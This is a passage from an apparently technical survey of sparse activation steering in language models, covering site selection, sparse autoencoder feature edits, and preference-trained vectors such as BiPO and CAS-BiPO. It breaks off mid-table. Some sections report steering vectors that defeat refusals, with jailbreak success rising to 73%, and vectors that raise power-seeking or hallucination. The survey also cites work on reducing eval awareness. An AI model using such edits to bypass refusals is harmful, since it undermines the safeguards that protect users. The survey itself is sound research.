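A high success rate also leaves open how exactly an edit reaches its goal and what else it changes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, makes these questions part of the definition. A site here is one attention head at one token position, or the output of a whole block in one layer. The edit adds a direction, multiplied by a strength, at each chosen site, and it has to meet three requirements:

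- It reaches the target. Each prompt has a required change in some measured output, such as the score of one answer minus the score of another. The error left after the edit is at most 0.4 times the required change.
- Its side effects are small. On other prompts, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit is at most 0.001 on average.
- The edit itself is small. The squared length of the change, added up over the sites and averaged over prompts, is at most 2.

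For example, if one prompt needs a rise of 4 and another a rise of 3, the required change has length 5. An edit that raises them by 3 and 2 leaves an error of 1 on each prompt, so the error has length 1.41. The ratio of the error's length to the required change's length is 0.28, which passes. Making no edit gives a ratio of 1.

The side-effect limit of 0.001 is strict. If a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, a shift to about 52% and 48% reaches the limit.

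*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, by Stoehr, Du and colleagues, multiplies a few activation vectors by learned numbers so that a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy" instead of "France". The training objective has one term for swapping the two answers, one for leaving other tokens alone and one for sparsity. Zhang's later paper turns similar aims into limits that an edit either meets or fails.

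### Choosing at most eight sites

Zhang selects up to eight sites greedily, each time adding the most useful one given those already chosen. One version, Driver-OMP, picks the site whose first-order effect best matches the remaining error and refits all the strengths after each addition. The other, Coverage-Driver, counts how much of the required change each site supplies on each prompt, ignoring any excess.

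Suppose we can choose two sites, and two prompts each need a change of 1. Site A gives the first and second prompts changes of (1, 0), site B gives (0.9, 0) and site C gives (0, 0.6). Ranking by total effect selects A and B, which gives the second prompt none of the change it needs. Both greedy rules include C, and refitting can increase C's strength until it supplies the full change.

Greedy selection thus avoids duplicates. But unlike DSI, it uses slopes measured once on the unedited model, so it misses interactions like the one in the x² example. Zhang also tried a slower search that tests up to 32 candidates in the real model before each addition. The table shows the error ratio on the prompts used for fitting. In the names task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to". In the other tasks, Qwen3-4B answers multiple-choice questions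 from MMLU.

| Selection | Names | MMLU humanities | MMLU science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Slower search | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Random sites | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |

The slower search did best on all three tasks, which again suggests that interactions matter. In a separate test on the names task, adding a second head to a single-head edit raised the average error from 0.59 to 0.70, but editing seven heads lowered it to 0.35.

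The advantage of greedy selection over ranking disappeared on new questions. In the attention-head version of the MMLU test, Coverage-Driver and ranking both had error ratios of 0.19 on new humanities questions and 0.17 on new science questions, while Driver-OMP had about 0.50 on both. All three methods jointly refit the strengths of their chosen sites, which may matter more than how they choose them.

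### Directions from the test question or from training

The good results on new questions depend on where the directions come from. For each MMLU question, Zhang makes a second version in which the correct option swaps places with a wrong one, then edits the model's activations on that version to try to restore its preference for the original letter. An "evaluation-pair" direction is the difference in activations between the two versions of the question being tested. A fixed direction is the average of such differences over the 12 training questions.

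Zhang runs six tests. The table shows five of them for Coverage-Driver, with eight runs per column. Reversal tests whether applying the opposite edit to the target prompt returns the output close to its starting value. Steady response tests whether the output rises consistently as the strength increases. In the feedback test, a program adjusts only the strength until the average output reaches a requested value. A dash marks a combination that Zhang did not test in this form.

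| Test | MMLU humanities, evaluation-pair | MMLU humanities, fixed | Sentiment, fixed | Refusal, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Reversal | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Steady response | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – | 8 of 8 |
| Feedback hits | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 | – | 21 of 40 |
| Side effects within limit | 0 of 8 | – | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With fixed directions, feedback reached 8 of 48 target values on the humanities questions, and 6 of those 8 were already on target before any edit. In the three runs where the output did not rise steadily with the strength, it fell. The feedback program raises the strength when the output is too low, which in those runs would have moved the output further from the target. The science questions gave nearly the same result, with evaluation-pair directions reaching 47 targets and fixed directions reaching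 7.

A likely reason is that the correct letter varies between questions. One question's direction pushes towards A and another's towards C, so their average doesn't push consistently towards any letter. An evaluation-pair direction avoids this because it already contains the answer. But computing it requires a version of the prompt that makes the model behave as wanted, and someone with that version would rarely need the edit.

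Refusal never met the target criterion with either kind of direction. Its response to strength was perfectly ordered in every run, and the edit moved it in the right direction, but 77–93% of the required change remained. The measure may be part of the reason, because it compares the probabilities of opening words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", whereas all 320 sample continuations from Qwen3-1.7B opened with a marker that starts the model's reasoning. None reached a final answer within the 16 tokens that Zhang generated, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edited model would refuse.

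Side effects exceeded the limit in nearly every run. The average divergence was 0.11 to 0.58 on the two MMLU tasks and 0.006 to 0.012 on sentiment. A divergence of 0.11 is like changing the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 72% and 28%. Only Driver-OMP on refusal came close, averaging 0.0011, with four of eight runs within the limit.

The MMLU figures overstate the damage to unrelated behaviour, because the 32 prompts used to measure it were also MMLU questions, each edited with its own evaluation-pair direction. Zhang also chose and fitted the edits in the MMLU and refusal runs without penalizing side effects or limiting the size of the edits. These runs show that editing only a few sites does not prevent side effects, but they do not show how small those effects could be if training took them into account.

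### What can be reused

The sixth test compares reusing only the sites with reusing the whole edit. Zhang chose sites on 16 humanities questions and measured recovery, the share of the gap in the average output that the edit closed, on 16 new ones. Recovery was 0.99 when Zhang kept the Driver-OMP sites but refitted their strengths to the new questions and used directions from the evaluation pairs. It was 0.02 when Zhang kept the sites, strengths and directions from training. Recovery on the science questions was also 0.99 and 0.02.

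The 0.99 recovery is weaker evidence for the chosen sites than it seems. Random sites with refitted strengths reached 0.76 on the same questions, so most of the recovery came from fitting the strengths to the test answers.

Results were more favourable for sentiment, where GPT-2 small had to move from negative to positive wording, which requires a similar change on most prompts. A completely frozen Coverage-Driver edit with eight sites closed 94% of the average gap on new prompts, though this varied widely between runs. Its error ratio was still 0.75, far above the limit of 0.4. The average can look right when an edit overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others, and a fixed edit cannot adjust to each prompt.

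DSI's edits are also frozen after training, yet editing 64 neurons gave 89% accuracy on new inputs because the task was different. The same edit can make Llama translate every word into French, since the model can already produce the translations. On the swapped MMLU questions, the edit itself has to supply a different letter each time.

An edit that is trained once and reused suits goals that need the same change on every input, such as writing in a particular language or style, or using less toxic wording. Finding sites that still work after the edit is refitted is not enough to show that the edit will work on new prompts without refitting. To test that, researchers have to fix the sites, strengths and directions before trying any new prompts, then measure the error on each prompt as well as the average.

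## Editing the features of a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far edit neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Many features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, respond to one recognisable topic, so changing a few of them should alter one aspect of the text without affecting the rest.

### Encode, edit, decode and correct

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the operation for a single feature. It has four steps:

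1. Encode the activation x to get a list z with the strength of every feature.
2. Decode z unchanged to get the reconstruction x̂, and store the error e = x − x̂.
3. Set the chosen feature f to a fixed strength α.
4. Decode the edited list, add e, and pass the result to the next layer.

The toy model from the first section shows why the error e has to be added back. After "The soup was", the model's activation is (1, 2, 0, 1), and its possible next words are "tasty", "awful" and "cold". Suppose an autoencoder has three features with the directions A = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 0, 1) and C = (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0). For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with the direction, subtracts 0.2 and sets a negative result to zero. This gives the features strengths of 2, 0.8 and 0. The decoder then returns (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0.8), so e is (−0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.2).

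| Edit | Error added back? | Vector passed on | Tasty, awful, cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| no autoencoder | – | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| none | no | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0.8) | 32%, 47%, 21% |
| C set to 1 | yes | (1.8, 1.4, 0, 1) | 57%, 26%, 17% |
| C set to 1 | no | (2, 1, 0, 0.8) | 80%, 11%, 9% |

No feature has changed in the second row, yet the model has lost more than half of its preference for "awful" over "tasty". The same kind of disturbance occurs in a real model at every token that passes through the autoencoder. The last row also overstates feature C's effect, because part of the rise to 80% comes from the faulty reconstruction.

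When the reconstruction error is added back, the new activation is x + (α − z_f)d_f, where x is the original activation, z_f is the feature's current strength, α is the strength it is set to, and d_f is its decoder direction. Setting a feature to a fixed strength therefore adds a multiple of its direction that depends on the input. If a method instead adds a constant to each chosen feature, the edit is an ordinary steering vector. The autoencoder then only helps choose the vector and is not needed when the model runs.

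### Averages over contrasting examples

*Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2025) describes sparse activation steering (SAS), which needs no training beyond the autoencoder. SAS runs a model on contrasting pairs of prompts, encodes the activations with the autoencoder, and uses the average feature strengths to find the features specific to a behaviour. On Gemma 2 models, steering vectors built from these features worked about as well as dense ones and were easier to combine.

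Some methods still select features using simple averages. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) computes the mean difference in each feature's strength between texts that show the behaviour and neutral texts, then builds a steering vector from the decoder directions of the k features with the largest differences. Sparse Representation Steering also isolates the features specific to a task and adjusts only those. In tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, it gave better control while preserving overall text quality.

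Other rules select features by how often they are active, or by how much can be learned about the model's behaviour from their strength (the mutual information). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four such rules. The table shows their success rates on two tasks, knowledge conflicts and sentiment.

| Selection rule | Llama 2 7B: conflicts, sentiment | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts, sentiment |
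|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.1%, 38.2% | 41.1%, 38.5% |
| CAA (no autoencoder) | 63.6%, 45.0% | 60.3%, 42.5% |
| Average strength | 68.5%, 59.7% | 58.5%, 46.9% |
| Frequency | 68.9%, 47.4% | 58.9%, 47.6% |
| Strength and frequency | 70.0%, 45.1% | 58.9%, 50.0% |
| Mutual information | 69.7%, 65.6% | 59.8%, 44.4% |

Editing features usually worked better than CAA, except on knowledge conflicts with Gemma, and no rule was best in every case. The choice of rule also affected fluency. On sentiment with Llama, a fluency score based on short word sequences fell from 4.43 without an edit to 4.26 with mutual information and 3.98 with average strength. The score was 4.37 with CAA, which changed the sentiment less often.

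### Choosing features by their predicted effect

Ranking features by averages treats them as independent, but their directions overlap. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.6, raising one feature by 1 also raises the encoder's input for the other by 0.6. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, accounts for this overlap when choosing features.

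Morise records how often each feature is active on the current text and on the target text, and measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two rates are equal. To predict what an edit would do, the method decodes it, encodes the result again and estimates the new rates. The predicted change in the total gap is approximately

t·z + ½ zᵀQz

where z lists the changes to the features, t holds their separate effects and Q their interactions. The program adds one feature at a time, always the one with the largest predicted improvement, and refits the strengths of those already chosen. A budget excludes features that would move the rates too far from those on general text.

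In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote a question about a given topic, and the edit was meant to make it one of seven kinds, such as a question about evidence or alternatives. A judge model classified the questions for 200 topics. The highest share of questions that matched the intended kind was above 90% for four kinds, about 70% for two and about 60% for one. Fluency dropped as the strength of the edit increased. On Gemma 2 9B, editing 100 features did better than prompting for five of the seven kinds, with an average format score of at least 4.9 out of 5. That comparison favours steering, because Morise reports the best result over many strengths and budgets for each kind.

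*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo et al., 2025) also selects features by optimisation. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, its method beat both CAA and steering with plain decoder directions, though stronger steering still reduced general capability.

### SAE-SSV: training a vector within a small set of features

The strengths themselves can also come from training. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, learn them from labelled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews. Their method has three stages:

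1. Rank every feature by its F-statistic, the variance between the two classes divided by the variance within them, and keep the top 128. The autoencoders have about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 and 32,000 for Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples, average their weights, and keep the smallest number of top-weighted features that best separates the classes.
3. Train a vector v that is zero for all other features.

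He et al. report that they get the same 128 features whether they train one classifier or 50. This follows from the design, because they use the F-statistic to select the 128 features before the classifiers rank them.

If z is the list of feature strengths on a text from the unwanted class, the edit changes it to z′ = z + v. The loss is

‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖² + 0.5 · L_LM + 0.01 · ‖v‖₁

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average strengths on wanted and unwanted text, and L_LM is a language-modelling loss that penalises poor text.

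The squared z′ parts of the first two terms cancel, leaving −2z′ · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) plus a constant. Its slope never changes, so the two terms keep pushing v in the direction of the mean difference however large v becomes, instead of holding z′ at the wanted average. The L1 penalty has a slope of only 0.01, which is too weak to stop the growth of any feature whose two averages differ by more than 0.005. Only L_LM can stop v from growing without limit.

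Tests on Llama 3.1 8B by He and colleagues gave results consistent with this. A judge model sorted the sentiment-steered texts into successes, texts that kept the original sentiment, and texts that were incoherent or otherwise unusable.

| Version | Success | Unusable text |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Vector before training | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Trained without L_LM | 28.6% | 43.3% |
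| Full method | 63.2% | 13.3% |

The second row is weaker evidence that training helps than it seems. The untrained starting vector is the mean difference scaled to length 1, while the ten largest entries of the trained vector alone give it a length of more than 9. Unless He and colleagues raised the strength to compensate, the untrained vector may have failed mainly because it was small.

The next table compares success rates for sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness. The edits moved text from negative to positive, from left-leaning to right-leaning and from factual to false, so a higher score in the last column means more invented content.

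| Model | Method | Sentiment | Politics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAA | 45.6% | 43.7% | 28.7% |
| | ITI | 41.1% | 45.2% | 31.2% |
| | SAE-SSV | 63.2% | 60.5% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CAA | 39.6% | 45.4% | 24.6% |
| | ITI | 41.2% | 42.1% | 22.3% |
| | SAE-SSV | 52.8% | 61.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | CAA | 42.3% | 39.3% | 19.8% |
| | ITI | 41.2% | 33.8% | 21.4% |
| | SAE-SSV | 48.5% | 55.0% | 27.2% |

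SAE-SSV also preserved the variety of the text better than CAA. For sentiment, a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 0.08 or 0.09 with SAE-SSV and fell by 0.32 to 0.42 with CAA. The entropy of the words, which drops when text becomes repetitive, fell by 0.07 to 0.11 with SAE-SSV and by 0.19 to 0.37 with CAA. Neither measure detects incoherence, because a random string of words is also varied.

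The share of unusable text is a better guide, and it rose sharply on new datasets. When He and colleagues applied the sentiment vector to Rotten Tomatoes reviews without retraining, success rose from 20.2% to 37.8% and unusable text from 16.7% to 28.7%. On TruthfulQA, the vector for false content raised success from 32.4% to 48.9%, but unusable text rose from 9.8% to 41.3%. The language-modelling loss had protected quality on text like the training data, but much of that protection was lost on the new datasets.

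### Gradient descent for each input

SAE-SSV adds the same vector to every input, while Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compute a new edit for each one. They introduced the method in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) and extended it in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026).

These interventions edit attention queries. An attention head weights each earlier token using the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one, so changing the query changes which tokens the head draws on. Each head of the edited layer has its own small autoencoder. In the 2026 version, for example, each autoencoder for Phi-3-mini turns the 96 numbers of a query into 256 features.

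For each class of text k, the method averages the feature strengths over examples to get a prototype cₖ. It then lets the model write an answer, encodes the queries for the prompt and answer, and defines the probability of the target class T as

P_T = exp(−‖z − c_T‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²)

The method takes gradient steps on z to increase log P_T, stopping when the gradient is nearly zero. The main version's objective has no term for sparsity or text quality, and this version does not limit how many features can change.

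Suppose there are two classes and two features, with the target class's prototype at (2, 0) and the other class's at (0, 2). An input at (0.5, 1.5) has a 2% probability of being in the target class. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the input to (0.89, 1.11) and raises that probability to 30%. The second moves it to (1.17, 0.83) and raises the probability to 80%. After that the steps get small, so the input stops short of the prototype. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas found that moving the input straight to the prototype made the outputs less varied.

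The gradient of log P_T is 2(c_T − Σₖ Pₖcₖ). With two classes, every step therefore points from one prototype to the other, which is the same direction as a mean difference, and the input determines only how far to go. With three or more classes, the input also affects the direction.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tested this on mazes written as text, where a program can check every answer. The target was a short path, a safe one that avoids walls, or a long one. They first fine-tuned each model on the task. The table shows the success rate for each type of path.

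| Model | CAA | Mean difference of features | Gradient steps, no autoencoder | Gradient steps on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 53.9%, 4.2%, 5.6% | 54.8%, 14.2%, 8.2% | 54.0%, 14.8%, 7.8% | 55.5%, 15.2%, 8.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 38.6%, 8.7%, 4.9% | 35.8%, 9.6%, 4.9% | 38.0%, 9.4%, 4.9% | 38.9%, 10.4%, 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8%, 4.2%, 4.1% | 39.5%, 7.9%, 4.8% | 39.9%, 9.3%, 5.0% | 40.4%, 9.6%, 5.9% |

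The autoencoder added at most 1.5 points to the same optimisation on ordinary queries. On Qwen, about 21% of paths were invalid, such as those that go through walls, compared with 20–40% for CAA. On Phi-3-mini, over 52% were invalid, compared with less than 39% for CAA.

For style, they steered feedback on C++ code towards six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. GPT-4o recognised the intended level in 25.4% of texts, compared with 21.1% without the autoencoder, 22.2% for CAA and 17% expected from guessing. Quality held up reasonably well, and the method had the highest AxBench score on five of the six levels, for example 0.95 for "understand", compared with 0.91 without the autoencoder.

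The prototypes may partly explain the low success rate. In the 2025 version, assigning texts to the nearest prototype gave the right level 43% of the time at the best layer, with 300 examples per level. Accuracy dropped to 37% with a stronger sparsity penalty on the autoencoder, so sparser features did not separate the styles better.

### Features that detect and features that produce

All of these methods choose features by their activity on text. But a feature that is active whenever a concept appears may not make the model write about that concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature's relation to the input and its effect on the output separately. They multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens whose logits it increases most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly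 activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they increased the feature's activation after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Raising the feature moderately had no visible effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

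Features rarely had both high input scores and high output scores. In a random sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse.

This helps explain why features did poorly in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every steering method. On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. LoRA scored 0.60 and 0.58, and prompting scored 1.07 at both layers. However, the filtered averages cover only the features that passed, so they do not measure performance on concepts that have no good feature. Arad and colleagues' formula also leaves out the reconstruction error, and this omission may have lowered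 their scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen found a closer link between detecting a concept and producing it. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches per forum. When they tuned the strength for each feature, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several forums, though prompting remained better. Removing their filter on the output score made only a modest difference, even at layer 17 of 42, where Arad and colleagues would expect mostly detectors.

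The two results may be compatible, because the output score is based on only the next token, while a topic can emerge over a whole answer. Jørgensen and Hansen also searched for features with unusually clear topics and then labelled each one to fit, which is easier than starting with a concept and finding a feature for it.

### One concept split over several features

An autoencoder often divides a concept among several similar features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, it might have one feature for complaints about films and another for complaints about food. A ranking based on film reviews would put the first near the top and the second near the bottom, although raising either could make a text more negative.

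Liu and colleagues found signs of this in their ranked lists. Some features far down the list pointed in nearly the same direction as a classifier trained on the behaviour. They also replaced the features ranked 51 to 100 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets did better than the original set, although the best of 32 would probably do so by luck even if the ranking were sound.

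Their remedy for feature splitting is to take the highest-ranked features and add the most similar ones from a longer list, multiplying each added feature's strength by its similarity. An added feature with an average strength of 3 and a similarity of 0.8 would get a strength of 2.4. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection rule, by an average of 1.4 points and at most 4.5, while fluency scores changed by no more than 0.04. Feature splitting is therefore a real but apparently small part of the problem, at least for methods that already edit many features.

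### Few autoencoders, trained for another purpose

Every model needs its own autoencoders, usually one for each layer to be edited, and outside users of a closed model can neither train nor apply them. Most of the experiments above use Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B because public sets of autoencoders exist for those models, and He and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters. Google has since trained autoencoders for all sizes of Gemma 3, and *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes steering the 27B version with them. Researchers can also train their own, as Morise did for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 77 million activation vectors and 65,536 features.

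A good autoencoder may still lack the feature an edit needs, because it is trained to reconstruct activations. If a concept appears in one of every 10,000 tokens and adds a vector of length 2 to the activation, ignoring it raises the average squared error by only 4/10,000. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that this training favours common topics, which may be why their method worked better with frequent tags.

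Making features easier to interpret does not reliably make them better for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three models to test whether more interpretable features also steer better. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, the study found some correlation, which was clearest in one type of autoencoder with few active features. When Jørgensen and Hansen ran their own tests, however, autoencoders with more active features steered about as well as those with few.

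A more direct remedy is to change what the autoencoder learns. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), which aims to remove specific knowledge from a model, adds a contrastive term to the usual reconstruction and sparsity losses. This term makes the feature lists of related texts more similar to each other and less similar to those of unrelated texts, which favours features that respond only to the target knowledge. The method requires training a new autoencoder for the target, so it loses the advantage of having one set of features for every purpose. YaPO instead keeps the existing autoencoder and trains the edit on preferred and rejected answers.

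## Training on preferred and rejected answers

An autoencoder learns its features by reconstructing activations, so its training doesn't favour features that change what the model writes. Pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, give a more direct signal. Developers commonly fine-tune chat models on such pairs, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the weights. The same kind of loss can instead train an edit to activations.

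### BiPO: one vector for both directions

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, started from a weakness of CAA, its assumption that activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer represent the behaviour the letter stands for. They let Llama 2 7B Chat keep writing after the letter. One question asked whether to keep a discovery of buried gold secret. After the letter for keeping it secret, the model wrote that it could not recommend doing so, even with CAA's wealth-seeking vector added.

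Their method, bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), uses complete answers instead of letters. Each training example has a question q, an answer r⁺ that shows the target behaviour and an answer r⁻ that shows the opposite. The loss for a vector v is

−log σ( dβ [ log( p(r⁺ | q, dv) / p(r⁺ | q) ) − log( p(r⁻ | q, dv) / p(r⁻ | q) ) ] )

where p(r | q, dv) is the probability of an answer when dv is added at one layer, p(r | q) is its probability without an edit, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. At each step, the program sets d to 1 or −1 at random. When d is 1, the loss falls if adding v favours the target answer. When d is −1, the program subtracts v, and the loss falls if this favours the opposite answer.

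Suppose β is 0.1 and the model gives one pair of answers these log-probabilities:

| Edit | Target answer | Opposite answer | Change in the gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −60 | −40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| v added | −50 | −45 | +15 | 0.20 |
| v subtracted | −66 | −38 | −8 | 0.37 |

With v added, the target gains 10 and the opposite answer loses 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 15) = 0.20. With v subtracted, the bracket is −6 − 2 = −8. Multiplying by d = −1 gives 8, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 8) = 0.37.

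The loss measures only the change from the unedited model. In the second row, the opposite answer is still about 150 times as likely as the target. The loss can also fall without the target answer becoming more likely. If adding v lowered the two log-probabilities to −62 and −59, the loss would be 0.17, the lowest so far, even though the model would be less likely to write either answer. An edit that damages the text can therefore have a low preference loss.

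In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The rating was 1.67 without an edit, 2.38 with BiPO's power-seeking vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. BiPO did no obvious damage, as accuracy on MMLU stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 45.9% for all four persona vectors tested. Adding a vector for jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) raised the share of malicious questions answered from 0% to 73%. When malicious questions were followed by text optimised to defeat refusal, subtracting the vector cut the success rate from 16% to 0%. CAA's vector made no difference in either of these tests on malicious questions.

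The bidirectional loss assumes that the opposite behaviour lies in the opposite direction. Wu, Yu and colleagues use a different kind of reversal in RePS, the method from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. Its positive edit adds a concept, and its negative edit removes information about that concept. RePS outperformed steering methods trained only to reproduce target text.

### CAS-BiPO: a mask over neurons

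BiPO's vector has no sparsity penalty and changes all 4,096 neurons of the edited layer in Llama 2 7B. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) adds a mask in a method called CAS-BiPO. The edit is α(m ⊙ v), where v is a unit vector, m is the mask, with one entry per neuron, and α is the strength. CAS-BiPO trains v and m together on BiPO's loss plus an L1 penalty on the mask, λ‖m‖₁.

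The user chooses a target sparsity τ, such as 0.9 for a mask that is 90% zeros. If ρ is the share of entries currently near zero, the penalty's weight is

λ = λ₀ exp(γ(τ − ρ))

The paper uses λ₀ = 0.0001 and γ = 5. With these settings, if the target is 90% zeros and the mask has 50%, the weight is about 0.00074. The weight falls to 0.0001 when the mask reaches the target, and lower if the mask exceeds it.

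However, both the formula for the loss and the printed algorithm multiply this penalty by BiPO's random sign, so half of the steps penalize large mask entries and the other half reward them. These effects cancel on average, so the penalty as printed does not push the entries towards zero overall, whatever its weight. Doan and colleagues describe the sign as deliberate, intended to promote sparsity for the target behaviour and discourage it for the opposite one, but both behaviours use the same mask.

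The exact zeros are introduced after training, when the program discards every neuron whose mask entry is below a threshold, for example a fixed fraction of the largest entry, and sets the remaining entries to 1. On power-seeking, target sparsities of 70%, 80% and 90% gave actual sparsities of 66%, 68% and 68%, so the target made almost no difference. A constant penalty gave 67%, compared with 35% for dense BiPO. Training evidently shrinks many entries, perhaps because the code applies the penalty without the random sign, or because the product of two learned numbers favours small values.

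In the sparsity tests, the edits for power-seeking and wealth-seeking kept 29–34% of the neurons, and those for hallucination and jailbreaking kept 43–45%. The paper's summary gives the share the method uses as 10–30%, but that range is the target.

The table compares the two methods at strength 2. A judge model rated the first three behaviours from 1 to 4, and the edits were meant to increase them. The ranges cover the three sparsity targets.

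| Behaviour | Dense BiPO | CAS-BiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 0% | 1.7–2.3% |

Doan and colleagues conclude that CAS-BiPO keeps 97–100% of the dense edit's effect on the first three. But they divide one raw score by the other on a scale that starts at 1, so even an edit that does nothing would seem to keep a large share of the effect. If the unedited model scored 1.67 on power-seeking, as it did in Cao and colleagues' test with a different judge, it would already have 57% of the dense edit's score. Measured from that baseline, CAS-BiPO would keep about 94% of the effect.

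When applied in reverse at strength −2, the sparse edits lowered the wealth-seeking score to 1.12–1.14, compared with 1.40 for dense BiPO. They also did better than dense BiPO on power-seeking at this strength.

The jailbreak results are harder to interpret. At strength 1, attacks succeeded 82% of the time with dense BiPO and 49% of the time with CAS-BiPO. At strength 2, no attacks succeeded with dense BiPO and slightly more did with CAS-BiPO, though a second judge put CAS-BiPO's rate higher, at 5–10%. Dense BiPO's drop from 82% to zero is suspicious. The judge counts an answer without harmful detail as a failed attack, so gibberish would also count, and Doan and colleagues report no measure of fluency.

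It is also unclear how much the learned mask contributes. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied worked with only a small share of their coordinates, so a dense BiPO vector might also work without its smallest entries. Doan and colleagues did not test the behaviour with a vector trimmed this way or with a random mask of the same size.

### YaPO: a vector over features

YaPO applies BiPO's loss to the features of a sparse autoencoder. It adds the trained vector to the feature strengths, sets negative values to zero, then decodes the result and corrects for the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the usual way. The loss printed in *YaPO* lacks its leading minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because minimising the loss as printed would favour the rejected answers.

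Setting negative strengths to zero makes the edit less symmetric than BiPO's. If a feature has a strength of 1 and the vector's entry for it is 3, adding the vector raises the strength by 3, but subtracting it lowers the strength by only 1. If the feature is inactive, subtracting the vector has no effect on it.

The loss contains no penalty on the vector. The optimiser applies weight decay, which shrinks entries but does not normally set them to zero. Some entries should still stay at exactly zero. All entries start at zero, where standard software gives the function that removes negative values a slope of zero, so a feature that is never active on the training text gets no gradient. But the autoencoder has about 68 active features at each token, and these change between tokens, so training probably moves thousands of entries. *YaPO* does not report how many entries end up nonzero. The method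 is sparse in the sense that it uses a sparse autoencoder, but there is no evidence that the finished edit changes only a few features.

The experiments used a new set of about 45,000 questions on everyday customs in countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco. Half of the questions name the country, and in the rest the model must infer it from dialect and context. On Gemma 2 2B, YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 in under 150 steps for Egypt and Nepal, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600 steps.

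*YaPO* attributes this to cleaner gradients in feature space. A simpler possible explanation is that YaPO's vector grows faster during training because it has about 65,000 entries, compared with 2,304 in BiPO's. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each entry by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of its gradient's size. At the same learning rate, a vector with 28 times as many entries can therefore grow in length about five times as fast.

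A lower loss did not always mean better answers. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy, then the average rating of open-ended answers on a ten-point scale, over both kinds of question. SAS is the earlier method that averages feature strengths without training.

| Language | No edit | CAA | SAS | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
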